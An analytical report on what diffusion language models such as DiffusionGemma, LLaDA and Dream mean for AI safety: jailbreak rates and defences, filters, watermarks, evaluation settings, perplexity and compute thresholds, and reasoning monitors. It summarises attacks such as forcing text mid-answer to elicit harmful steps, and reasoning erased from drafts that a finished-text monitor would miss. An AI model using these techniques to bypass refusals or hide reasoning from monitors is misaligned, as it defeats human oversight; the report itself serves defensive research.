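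Before instruction tuning, Dream gave fewer unsafe answers than LLaDA in Wang, Shi and colleagues' test, so some of Qwen2.5's caution may have carried over. This evidence is weak and indirect because the two models also differ in their training data, which could explain the gap instead.

Researchers could test directly, and at low cost, whether safety training carries over. They could send the same harmful requests to Gemma 4 and to DiffusionGemma in both its modes, which would separate the effect of the extra training from that of parallel generation. Because harmful responses are rare, they would need about 2,300 requests per mode to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, and StrongREJECT has only about 300. They should also include harmless requests that look dangerous, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test with only harmful requests.

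### Training defences for any order

Letting a model generate text in any order creates weaknesses that left-to-right safety training did not cover. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and researchers measure defences against them by the share of attempts that still produce a harmful answer.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, trained models to stop wherever harmful text appears. They took harmful answers, blanked random tokens and taught the model to fill every blank with the marker that ends a text. Harmless answers and refusals stayed in the training data with their normal targets, so the model also learned when not to stop. The table gives the average success rate over plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak:

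| Model | As released | After refusal examples | After preference training | After A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 51.5% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 58.4% | 49.6% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 36.4% | 22.7% | 2.8% |

Training on refusal examples alone helped little against jailbreaks. The preference training in the table, which used LLaDA 1.5's noise-reduction method, worked much better on LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA 1.5 as released had already had preference training for general quality but was hardly safer than LLaDA, so the choice of preferences probably matters as much as the method.

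A2D did best on all three models, with little loss of ability. LLaDA's mathematics score fell from 41.4 to 40.6, and its coding score rose from 32.6 to 35.0. None of the harmless but dangerous-looking requests in a standard test triggered a refusal. These are good results, but they cover five known types of test, and attackers can adapt once a defence is public.

Wang, Shi and colleagues found that refusal words such as "sorry" usually became the leading prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps. Signs of refusal appeared during denoising in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the sampler fixed them in place in only 4.1%, compared with 98% of safe answers. Their defence, which needs no retraining, makes the sampler keep a refusal word once it has persisted for a while. They report lower attack success on LLaDA and Dream with little loss of usefulness.

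Researchers disagree about which part of the answer matters most for safety. When Wang, Shi and colleagues placed a refusal at the start of the untuned LLaDA's blank answer, the model's unsafe rate fell from 86.3% to 7.7%. The same sentence placed three quarters of the way through lowered the rate only to 41.9%. Xie, Song and Luo (2025) conclude in *Where to Start Alignment?* that the middle matters more, and they used reinforcement learning to train refusals into tokens 20 to 60. Their test changed the wording along with the position, so it is weaker evidence about position. A2D trains every position, so it does not depend on which one matters most.

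### Revising unsafe text

A diffusion sampler can in principle repair part of an answer without starting again. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) check the first block of 32 tokens once it is complete. If a small classifier labels the block unsafe, the sampler blanks it and most of the prompt, then rewrites the block while steering the activations towards refusal. This cut the average attack success rate from 41.4% to 22.7% on LLaDA, but only from 18.5% to 17.3% on Dream.

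At least in masked models, repairing risky tokens takes a deliberate step. In successful jailbreaks of LLaDA, 80% of the risky tokens still looked risky 32 steps later, because ordinary sampling doesn't revise tokens it has already filled in.

Uniform-noise models can change any token at any step, so a defence can act on the whole text throughout generation. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) compare the activation at each position with averages for harmful and safe text. Where the activation is closer to the harmful average, they push the predictions away from a reference set of unsafe examples. This cut the unsafe rate by about a third on a uniform-noise model called UDLM, from 68.5% to 45.9%, and by about a quarter on an untuned masked LLaDA, from 38.6% to 29.4%. The models and prompts differed, so the comparison doesn't show that uniform noise caused the larger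 drop.

An autoregressive server can also discard an unsafe answer and generate another. A diffusion model may have an advantage because it can replace the unsafe part and keep the rest, but DiffusionGemma can do this only until it finishes a canvas.

The measured gains also depend heavily on the judge. Yusuf and colleagues retested the defence from *DiffuGuard* (2025) on Dream. The defence makes the sampler's choices less greedy and repairs blocks that look unsafe. Attack success fell from 82.0% to 33.3% under one automated judge, but under another the unsafe share rose from 80.7% to 84.0% on the same kind of attack. The defence also badly damaged the text, raising its perplexity from 11 to 537, so the first judge may have counted gibberish as safe. Results for the undefended model vary between papers too. On a shared benchmark and against the same attack, unmodified Dream failed 46.5% of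 the time in Lee and colleagues' tests and 82.0% in Yusuf and colleagues'. A difference of a few points between defences in separate papers therefore means little.

### Filters that read blocks

An output filter for an autoregressive model can check the text as it streams and stop the answer at any token. The same filter wasn't trained to classify a diffusion model's unfinished canvas, where text is mixed with random words or blanks. The simplest change is to wait until the block is finished, so that classifiers built for ordinary text can check it. Several of the studies above used one such classifier, Llama Guard, to judge diffusion models' answers.

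A filter doesn't have to wait long for DiffusionGemma to finish a block. With one user, a block takes about 0.18 seconds, while Gemma 4 needs 1.25 seconds to write as many tokens. The user sees nothing until the block is finished anyway. The filter can also judge whole sentences, whereas a streaming filter may have to act on half of one.

The filter's speed matters more when the model writes faster. Suppose the filter takes 50 milliseconds to check 256 tokens. If the model pauses for each check, Gemma 4 takes about 4% longer to write its text, while DiffusionGemma takes 28% longer to write each canvas. The server can avoid most of that delay by checking one canvas while the model writes the next, and discarding the second if the first fails the check. The server would also need to give the filter the earlier canvases, because a harmful passage can start in one and end in another.

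Some filters can act before a block is finished. When a request is unsafe, a model trained with A2D assigns the end marker a high probability at the first blank in its first pass. By stopping there, Jeung and colleagues ended unsafe requests up to 19.3 times faster. Lee and colleagues' classifier, which reads activations the model has already computed, adds almost no delay, but it runs only once, after the first block. It could miss an answer that turns harmful later, so a deployed version would have to check every block.

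### Watermarks

A common watermark for autoregressive models uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The sampler then slightly favours green ones. Someone with the key can recreate the division at every position and count. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 ordinary tokens should contain about 100 green ones. With 130, the score is

$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 4.2$$

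standard deviations above chance, which is strong evidence of a watermark.

A diffusion sampler may fill a position while the token before it is still blank, so it can't compute which tokens are green. One solution, from *A Watermark for Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), doesn't use neighbouring tokens. It generates a sequence of keys in which certain patterns are unusually common, and the detector looks for those patterns.

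*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) still bases the watermark on neighbouring tokens, but when a neighbour is blank, it averages over the tokens that might fill it. On texts averaging 275 tokens, this watermark was easier to detect than Chen and colleagues' and another that ignores order, for the same effect on text quality. The averaging takes substantial computation at every step, according to *LR-DWM* (2026), which proposes a scheme that needs less. The 2025 method also fails if the sampler always takes the most likely token, because it works by shifting random choices.

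A third method, DMark, also works backwards. If the token to the right is already known, the sampler favours choices that would make that token green. According to LR-DWM's comparison, DMark stores a table covering every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. DiffusionGemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens has about 69 billion pairs, so the table would take 8.6 gigabytes at one bit per pair. *TIDEmark* (2026) marks several tokens jointly, which suits samplers that fill many positions per pass.

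Watermarking DiffusionGemma's text would pose two further problems. Its tokens can change after their neighbours have been chosen, so a mark placed early might not survive in the final text. Its sampler also accepts most tokens only when they are nearly certain, and the second training stage made its predictions even more certain. A watermark works by shifting uncertain choices, so it may be harder to detect in DiffusionGemma's text than in Gemma 4's.

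## Whether evaluations and thresholds still measure the right thing

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and some rules use measurements such as training compute to decide which models need extra precautions. Most tests of dangerous abilities would work on a diffusion model, because they grade the finished work regardless of the order in which the model wrote it. But the scores depend on decoding settings that autoregressive models don't have, so a careless test can miss much of what a model can do. Thresholds would transfer less well. For a diffusion model trained from scratch, a compute threshold would take effect too early, while a perplexity threshold might take effect too late. Diffusion drafting (outcome A) causes neither problem, because the main model stays the same.

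### What each kind of test depends on

| Kind of test | Example | On a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the finished work | an agent has to break into a practice server | works unchanged |
| Compare the likelihoods of answer options | multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge | the score depends on how the tester estimates likelihood |
| Force the opening of an answer | the answer has to begin with "Sure, here is how" | works, but covers only one of many positions |
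| Resample from the middle | regenerate the reasoning after a chosen sentence | matches the original process only between canvases |

Likelihood tests are the easiest to repair. Exact scoring raised LLaDA's average on six multiple-choice tests by about 4 points compared with the usual bound, so a tester who used the bound would have underestimated the model's knowledge. The bound also takes more computation. Wang and colleagues estimated it by averaging 128 random samples, which would require 512 passes for a question with four options, while an autoregressive model needs four. A tester can avoid both problems by asking for the letter of the right option. A masked model then has a single blank to fill, so there is only one possible order, and one pass gives the exact probability of every letter.

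In a forced-opening test, the tester writes a compliant start to the model's reply and checks whether the model still refuses. DiffusionGemma can take this test unchanged, because the tester can add the opening to the prompt and let the model denoise the next canvas. But anyone who controls the sampler can also fix words in the middle or at the end of a canvas. Yuan and colleagues point out that diffusion models can fill in text around fixed passages without extra training. This is useful for editing, but it also lets an attacker fix a harmful conclusion and have the model write the steps leading to it. A refusal test for a diffusion model should therefore force text at several positions.

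Resampling shows how much a particular sentence in the reasoning matters. The tester cuts the text after that sentence, generates many new continuations and counts how often the outcome changes. With an autoregressive model, the continuations come from exactly the distribution that produced the original. DiffusionGemma drafts all 256 tokens of a canvas together, so if the cut falls after token 100, the first 100 tokens and the other 156 originally influenced each other. Starting a fresh canvas at the cut removes that mutual influence, so the new continuations come from a different process.

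Cutting at the boundaries between canvases avoids the problem, but a 4,000-token answer has only about 15 of them. The alternative is to save the whole state at a denoising step, including the vectors that carry predictions to the next step, and restart from there.

### Settings that change the score

An autoregressive model has few important decoding settings, mainly the temperature, which controls how random its choices are. For DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind recommends values for five: the canvas length, the maximum number of denoising steps, the entropy limits for accepting tokens and for stopping early, and the temperature, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during denoising. Users can also turn thinking on or off and choose between diffusion and autoregressive generation. Those two choices alone can raise the AIME score of the same weights from 50.8 to 84.2. A tester who used only the diffusion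 mode would report at most 69.1, but the relevant figure for misuse is 84.2 because anyone can download the weights and run them autoregressively.

The released DiffusionGemma gained little from more than 48 denoising steps per canvas, but before its second training stage the model kept improving up to 192. A developer who tested that earlier checkpoint with the final model's step limit would have underestimated it. Evaluators therefore can't rely on one fixed number of steps for every model, or even for one model throughout its training.

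Raising the maximum number of steps may not be enough to make DiffusionGemma use more of them. It usually stops after about 12, so a higher maximum affects only the canvases that would have reached the current limit of 48. To get more steps on the rest, the tester also has to tighten the stopping rule or make the sampler accept fewer tokens at each step.

Some abilities, such as DiffusionGemma's skill at Sudoku, appear only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also improve autoregressive models, but they never have to learn a good order for filling in an answer.

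Speed matters in tests with a time limit. With thinking on and a single user, DiffusionGemma takes about 2.7 seconds to write an average answer and Gemma 4 about 35, so DiffusionGemma can make 13 attempts in the time Gemma 4 needs for one. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success and the model can check the result, as in some hacking tasks, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

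$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 49\%.$$

A test that allows each model one attempt would miss this advantage.

### A minimal search before reporting an upper limit

A score at the default settings shows what ordinary users will get. To estimate the most a diffusion model can do, a tester needs at least the following steps:

1. Split the tasks at random into a search half and a reporting half.
2. On the search half, run the default settings with thinking on and off, in every generation mode the weights support.
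3. Double the maximum number of denoising steps and tighten the stopping rule. Repeat until two doublings in a row bring no clear gain.
4. Vary the limit for accepting tokens, the temperature and, if the model supports it, the block size. Then try the best values together.
5. If outsiders will have the weights, fine-tune on similar but harmless tasks and repeat the search.
6. Run the best configuration and the defaults on the reporting half, and publish both scores with their margins of error.

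The split prevents luck from inflating the result. Suppose ten configurations are equally good and each solves half of 100 tasks on average. The standard error of each score is 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 7.7 points too high on average. Errors on the same tasks will usually be correlated, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it.

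The search is practical for most tests. Going from 12 to 192 passes per canvas takes 16 times as much computation, but a tester can run the search on a subset of the tasks. For long agent tasks, a small pilot may have to be enough.

The report should record every configuration tried, including the failures, so that others can judge how thorough the search was. For each configuration it should give:

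- the exact weights and the generation mode
- the block size, and both the maximum and the average number of steps
- the rules for accepting tokens and stopping, and the temperature schedule
- the length of the answers, the number of attempts and the time allowed

Testers should also save the intermediate canvases for at least a sample of runs, because the finished text may leave out a step that the model used.

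### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using perplexity to decide when developers should slow down. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI progress comes mostly from training better predictors of text, so developers should compare models by how well they predict it. It proposes "common limits" that developers would not cross until they reached a safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

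Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, but he predicted further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity (average loss per token) of about 0.68 to 0.70 (essay quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's models have gone from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, estimates that the figure has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 takes less than eight months.

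Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news account of the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also objects that developers could raise a model's measured loss while barely reducing its ability, and that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

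Open models give a rough estimate of how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). If that holds for closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially if a limit made developers concentrate on improvements that don't lower perplexity.

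The score also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 320 with an average loss of 0.625. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks better per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens makes the scores comparable, provided everyone uses the same test text.

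### Which perplexity a diffusion model has

No such simple correction works for diffusion, because one model can have several perplexities. The same full-sequence models had a compute multiple of 17.8 when scored by the likelihood bound and 12.8 when scored by exact likelihood. Exact scoring doesn't work for samplers that revise their tokens, such as DiffusionGemma's.

If a regulator sets a minimum allowed loss, a reported bound can make a model appear to comply when it doesn't. The regulator needs to know that the loss is not below the limit, but the bound only guarantees that the loss is not above the reported value. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a developer reports a bound of 0.74. In Turok and colleagues' tests of full-sequence models, the exact loss was 0.05 to 0.07 below the bound. With the same gap, this model's loss would be 0.67 to 0.69, which is below the limit.

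Even when loss is computed exactly, it may not have the same relationship to ability in diffusion models as in autoregressive ones. Wang and colleagues' full-sequence diffusion models lagged much further behind autoregressive models in exact loss than on benchmarks, where they needed only about three times the compute to match them. The size of this effect is uncertain, but if a loss limit set using autoregressive models also applied to diffusion models, it would probably allow diffusion models that are more capable than the autoregressive models it allows.

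Perplexity is an imperfect measure even within one model family. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity, because a model can also lower its perplexity by being more confident when it is right.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit as one part of a larger set of rules, but they see a risk of gaming. For example, a model that never writes the letter "Z" could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. They also ask what would count as gaming if a company switched from next-token prediction to another objective, such as predicting masked tokens. Masked diffusion models learn this way, so a developer could end up outside the rule without trying to evade it.

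They suggest that auditors could train a model briefly to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. The same idea could work for diffusion models. An auditor could fine-tune one to predict the next token and then measure its perplexity in the ordinary way. The result would still understate the model's abilities if the fine-tuning was too short.

The proposed limit applies to the first stage of training, but a model can be converted after that stage. Google DeepMind, for example, started its conversion from Gemma 4's finished weights, after reinforcement learning. The simplest rule would give a converted model the perplexity of the autoregressive model it came from. That would keep it inside the system, but would not count anything it gained or lost in conversion.

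### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs. The model's provider then has to evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, and diffusion changes how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

A diffusion model trained from scratch on fresh text would reach the threshold while it was still relatively weak. With the compute multiples from Wang and colleagues, a full-sequence model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOPs would have the loss of an autoregressive model trained with

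$$\frac{10^{25}}{12.8} \approx 7.8 \times 10^{23}.$$

For the best design, the equivalent is about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ with 32-token blocks and $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ with 4-token blocks. These multiples come from models trained with about a hundred-thousandth as much compute, so they may not hold at this scale. If they do, the threshold would burden some diffusion models unnecessarily but would rarely miss a dangerous one. The Act lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the European Commission designate models below it as posing one.

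A careless count could have the opposite effect. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, but a single-network block-diffusion model processes both a clean and a noisy copy of every text, which roughly doubles the compute. For a dense model of this kind with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, which is below the threshold, while the real figure is about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$. Regulators should ask for the number of operations actually performed.

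Conversion can push a model over the threshold without making it more capable. The earlier rough estimate was that conversion adds about 20% to the original training compute, so an autoregressive model trained with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs would end up at $1.08 \times 10^{25}$, even if its benchmark scores fell by several points, as Gemma 4's did.

The threshold may have too little effect when an outsider converts an open-weight model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A conversion that takes 20% falls below that, so the main evaluations on file would be the original developer's, which covered a model that generates text differently and may refuse differently. Requiring new tests after any change in the method of generation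 would close this gap with little extra work.

Tests on the finished system avoid most of these counting problems. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan wants developers to track a model's overall ability after all its training, along with its loss. For a diffusion model, the accuracy of that measurement depends on how well testers search over settings.

### Where safety frameworks assume readable reasoning

At least one leading developer's safety framework has relied explicitly on readable reasoning. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when its models need extra safeguards, suggested automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as an early safeguard against models that might undermine human control. They also noted that developers might need other safeguards once a model could reason effectively in ways that people can't monitor.

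Such a provision would need to specify whether "explicit reasoning" covers only the finished text or also the intermediate canvases. A diffusion model with a thinking mode would seem to satisfy the provision, because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. But a monitor that reads only the finished text would miss the 3 that DiffusionGemma used in the "Gold" task and then erased.

Pachocki expects today's main methods of checking alignment, including chain-of-thought monitoring, to get worse as perplexity falls, and gives replacing them as an example of a milestone. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing that autoregressive models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. A perplexity limit would therefore also restrict hidden reasoning to some extent. It would restrict it less in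 diffusion models, because their hidden reasoning may also depend on the number of denoising steps, which perplexity doesn't measure.

Frameworks could avoid depending on one kind of model by requiring a result instead of a method. Kaplan also proposes tracking how well models can evade monitoring, which developers could test on a diffusion model using whatever record its monitor reads. The test would have to use the same settings and saved drafts as deployment, because a monitor that reads every draft in the laboratory may get only the finished text in deployment, where speed matters.

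## Estimating how much would have to be rebuilt

If a block-diffusion model reached the top three (outcome B), safety researchers would have to redo about 28% of their current work. The figure is about 38% for a model that refines whole answers at once (outcome C) and zero for diffusion drafting (outcome A). Because B and C are unlikely, the expected share by the end of 2030 is about 3%. These are the author's estimates, and they depend heavily on how much effort it takes to adapt a tool, which nobody has measured.

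### Keep, adapt or rebuild

In the table, "keep" means a method works as it is, "adapt" means it should work after changes researchers can already describe, and "rebuild" means a basic assumption fails and the method needs a new design. The last column is for continuous diffusion models that refine at least 2,000 tokens as vectors and convert them to text only at the end, so one that reached the top three would also count as C.

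| Safety work (author's marks) | Diffusion as accelerator | Block diffusion | Whole answers | Continuous vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitors | keep: same text | adapt: read the drafts too | rebuild: reasoning has no fixed order | rebuild: drafts aren't words |
| Probes and autoencoders | keep: same activations | adapt: choose when to read | adapt: cover all noise levels | adapt: autoencoders work on image diffusion |
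| Circuit analysis | keep: same network | adapt: trace each pass | rebuild: long arguments span many passes | rebuild: no readable stopping points |
| Refusal and preference training | keep: same model | adapt: estimate likelihoods | adapt: correct for a looser bound | adapt: same examples, new loss |
| Filters | keep: same text | keep: read finished blocks | keep: read the finished answer | keep: read the finished answer |
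| Watermarks | keep: same sampling rule | rebuild: neighbours may be blank | rebuild: neighbours may be blank | rebuild: no token choices until the end |
| Capability tests | keep: same scores | adapt: search more settings | adapt: search more settings | adapt: search more settings |
| Likelihood-based tests | keep: exact likelihood | adapt: change the scoring | adapt: change the scoring | rebuild: scores apply to vectors |
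| Policy thresholds | keep: same model | adapt: count actual compute | adapt: allow for weaker models | adapt: allow for weaker models |

Some marks are debatable. Probes might deserve a "keep" under block diffusion, because *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* reports that they largely transfer. The researchers trained probes for 56 concepts on Gemma 4 and ran them on DiffusionGemma under both causal and bidirectional attention. They also transferred steering vectors for 11 concepts and a Jacobian lens, which estimates an activation's average effect on later output. The lens result is encouraging because Engels and colleagues had struggled with the simpler logit lens.

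"Adapt" is still the safer mark because the probes read complete texts at their last token, whereas a monitor would have to read canvases that are still changing. According to the same post, the results may also not hold for diffusion models that don't start from a pretrained language model.

It is also hard to say whether reasoning monitors would have to be rebuilt. The post found that DiffusionGemma stays accurate when only the most likely token at each position passes between steps, provided that the sampler is gentler and may take up to 96 steps. A monitor could then read one token per position instead of eight. But less likely tokens can also affect the answer. When asked for a letter and the letter three places after it, the model was on course to answer G and J. The researchers raised the probability of H in the vectors while leaving G the most likely letter, and one step later the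 answer changed from J to K, for a reason that a record of only the top tokens would not have shown.

Circuit analysis is rated "adapt" for block diffusion because researchers have already traced circuits in diffusion models by combining the effects of all denoising steps. It still needs a new measure of behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that many studies use the next predicted token, such as "yes" or "no" to a harmful request, as the sign of what a model will do, but a diffusion model predicts many tokens at once. If a model generates the whole answer together instead of in blocks, a long argument could develop across many passes before any text becomes final, and no published method traces causes from pass to pass.

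### Turning the marks into a share

Counts of published papers give a rough measure of where safety effort goes. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* examined 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as safety papers and sorted those into 17 areas. The areas don't exactly match the rows above, so some of the splits below are guesses.

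| Safety work | Papers counted | Number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitors | monitoring and control | 62 | 3.2% |
| Probes and autoencoders | two thirds of interpretability | 438 | 22.5% |
| Circuit analysis | one third of interpretability | 219 | 11.2% |
| Refusal and preference training | alignment training and scalable oversight | 621 | 31.9% |
| Filters | nine tenths of safeguards | 179 | 9.2% |
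| Watermarks | one tenth of safeguards | 20 | 1.0% |
| Capability tests | nine tenths of red-teaming, dangerous capabilities, scheming, model organisms and biorisk | 345 | 17.7% |
| Likelihood-based tests | one tenth of the same areas | 38 | 2.0% |
| Policy thresholds | policy and governance | 26 | 1.3% |

Scalable oversight means supervising models on work that people struggle to judge, and model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. The weights leave out 380 papers in areas with no matching row. Most of those are on adversarial robustness, which was already the largest area in 2020–2022, so many of them probably concern image classifiers.

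If $w_i$ is the weight of a row and $r_i$ the fraction of its work that researchers would have to redo, the total is

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i.$$

The main estimate sets $r$ to 0 for "keep", 0.3 for "adapt" and 1 for "rebuild". For block diffusion, the "adapt" rows have a combined weight of 89.8% and watermarks are the only "rebuild", so

$$R = 0.3 \times 89.8\% + 1.0\% \approx 28\%.$$

To get an expected share, multiply each total by the probability that the outcome happens by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone confirms it. Those probabilities are 75% for A, 10% for B and 1.6% for C:

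$$0.75 \times 0 + 0.10 \times 28\% + 0.016 \times 38\% \approx 3.4\%.$$

This slightly overcounts if B and C both happen. The same calculation for the end of 2028 gives about 1.6%.

| Assumptions (author's estimates) | Accelerator | Block diffusion | Whole answers | Continuous vectors | Expected by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0% | 28% | 38% | 39% | 3.4% |
| Adapting costs 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 23% | 25% | 1.4% |
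| Adapting costs 0.5 | 0% | 46% | 53% | 54% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning monitors get 30% of the weight | 0% | 29% | 55% | 56% | 3.7% |
| All nine rows get equal weight | 0% | 34% | 50% | 58% | 4.2% |
| All 2,328 papers count, with the extra areas unaffected | 0% | 23% | 32% | 33% | 2.8% |

For block diffusion, the total ranges from 10% to 46% depending on how much work it takes to adapt a tool, but only from 23% to 34% depending on the weights. For whole answers, the weight on reasoning monitors also matters a great deal, and conference papers probably understate that weight. The count leaves out preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears, and it includes only nine papers on control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned.

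The expected share of 3.4% is a reasonable guide to how much effort to put into preparing, but the actual share will most likely be zero, with a small chance of being much larger than 3.4%. The estimate counts only models in the top three. A company that deploys a weaker diffusion model for customer service would also need working monitors and filters for it.

### How quickly researchers have adapted their tools

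Google released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026, according to its launch post, and Engels and colleagues published their transparency study the same month, at most 20 days later. The work took longer than that gap suggests, because the team worked at Google DeepMind and the study grew out of an earlier internal project on text diffusion. One member had built the software for studying the model's internals, and another could explain its design decisions. Asaria and colleagues' study of the order in which DiffusionGemma settles tokens also appeared in June, and the post on probes and steering was online by mid-August.

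Interpretability researchers were slower to study earlier diffusion models. LLaDA came out in February 2025, and a year later Wang, Jiang and colleagues published what they describe as the first framework for applying sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models. They found that the usual method was "not plug-and-play".

Mamba, the state-space model without attention, provides a second case. It appeared in December 2023, and by April 2024 Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, had applied three transformer tools to Mamba and another recurrent model:

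- Steering worked, though often more weakly. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data.
- A tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens at every layer, as it does in transformers.
- Probes could recover the right answer from models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt.

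The researchers also found they could steer Mamba by changing the running state it carries along the text, a method transformers don't offer.

Some findings transferred along with the methods. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), also from April, traced the recall of facts to the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, much as in transformers. Circuit analysis followed in July, when Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied how a model with 370 million parameters works out which person in a sentence received something. They could adapt an existing automatic circuit-finding method, but they still had to work out a new mechanism. They found that layer 39 of 48 was a bottleneck and that it shifted information about each name one position forward, for reasons they couldn't explain.

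These cases suggest that first results take weeks with inside help and four to twelve months without it. They are weaker evidence of how long it takes to make a tool reliable enough for developers to rely on. The Mamba studies used small models, and Mamba still generates one token at a time, so they tested a change in architecture but not in generation order.

### Would diffusion be a reset?

Some researchers have long worried that a change of method would make earlier safety work irrelevant. *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, a 2018 blog post, questions whether solutions to medium-term problems will help with long-term ones if the underlying technology changes. It recommends that people decide how much to bet on current safety work partly by how strong they think the current paradigm is. One way to do that is to multiply the probability of a change by the amount of research that would have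 to be rebuilt, as above.

*Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* disagrees, arguing that tests of outward behaviour transfer unchanged, that interpretability transfers fairly well, and that most training experiments can simply be rerun. One reason it gives for optimism about interpretability is that any general system needs only a small part of its knowledge for a given task, so researchers can look for the few active parts whatever the design. It accepts that work on chains of thought would transfer poorly.

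The second view fits diffusion better. The post defines a language-model AI as one trained by gradient descent, first on large amounts of data and then through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Diffusion language models meet that definition, so the post's argument was about larger changes than a switch to diffusion.

The weakest point of the 28% estimate is its assumption that different models learn similar internal representations. If they don't, a test that reliably detects flattery in one kind of model may be useless on another, as the post acknowledges. Even MDLM and SEDD, which share an architecture, learned very different features. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma have enough in common for probes to transfer between them, presumably because one started from the other's weights. How a developer makes a diffusion model may therefore matter more than its use of diffusion. The estimate is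 probably too high for a model converted from an existing one and too low for one trained from scratch.

The reset view is strongest on reasoning monitors. They account for only 3.2% of the papers, but *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a summary by Engels and colleagues, calls chain-of-thought monitoring "load-bearing" in many safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy). If the monitor stopped working, a safety case that relies on it could fail even if almost all the other research still held. A developer can therefore lose a much larger share of its protection than the share of research that has to be redone.

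### Preparations that pay off either way

The most useful preparation is for developers to measure monitorability throughout training and consider the results when deciding what to train and deploy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) recommends this and lists four threats to readable reasoning: drift away from ordinary English, direct training pressure on the reasoning, indirect training pressure, and reasoning in vectors instead of text. Only the last requires a new kind of model, so the measurements would be useful even if diffusion models never reached the frontier.

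Researchers can also use DiffusionGemma now to practise on hidden reasoning. Engels and colleagues list 24 open problems, and two of them matter most here. One is the single-canvas monitoring test, which would show whether "adapt" is too optimistic. The other is to train a version of the model that plans during denoising and hides the plan from its final answer, then check whether monitors detect the plan. Methods that work could also be tried on autoregressive models that reason in vectors.

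Toolmakers could add a step number to the layer and position that already identify each activation. An autoregressive model would use only one step, so the change would add little overhead. They should also make patching work well with mixture-of-experts models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that changing an activation in one layer can change which experts later layers use, making the effect hard to interpret. That problem already affects many autoregressive models, as well as DiffusionGemma.

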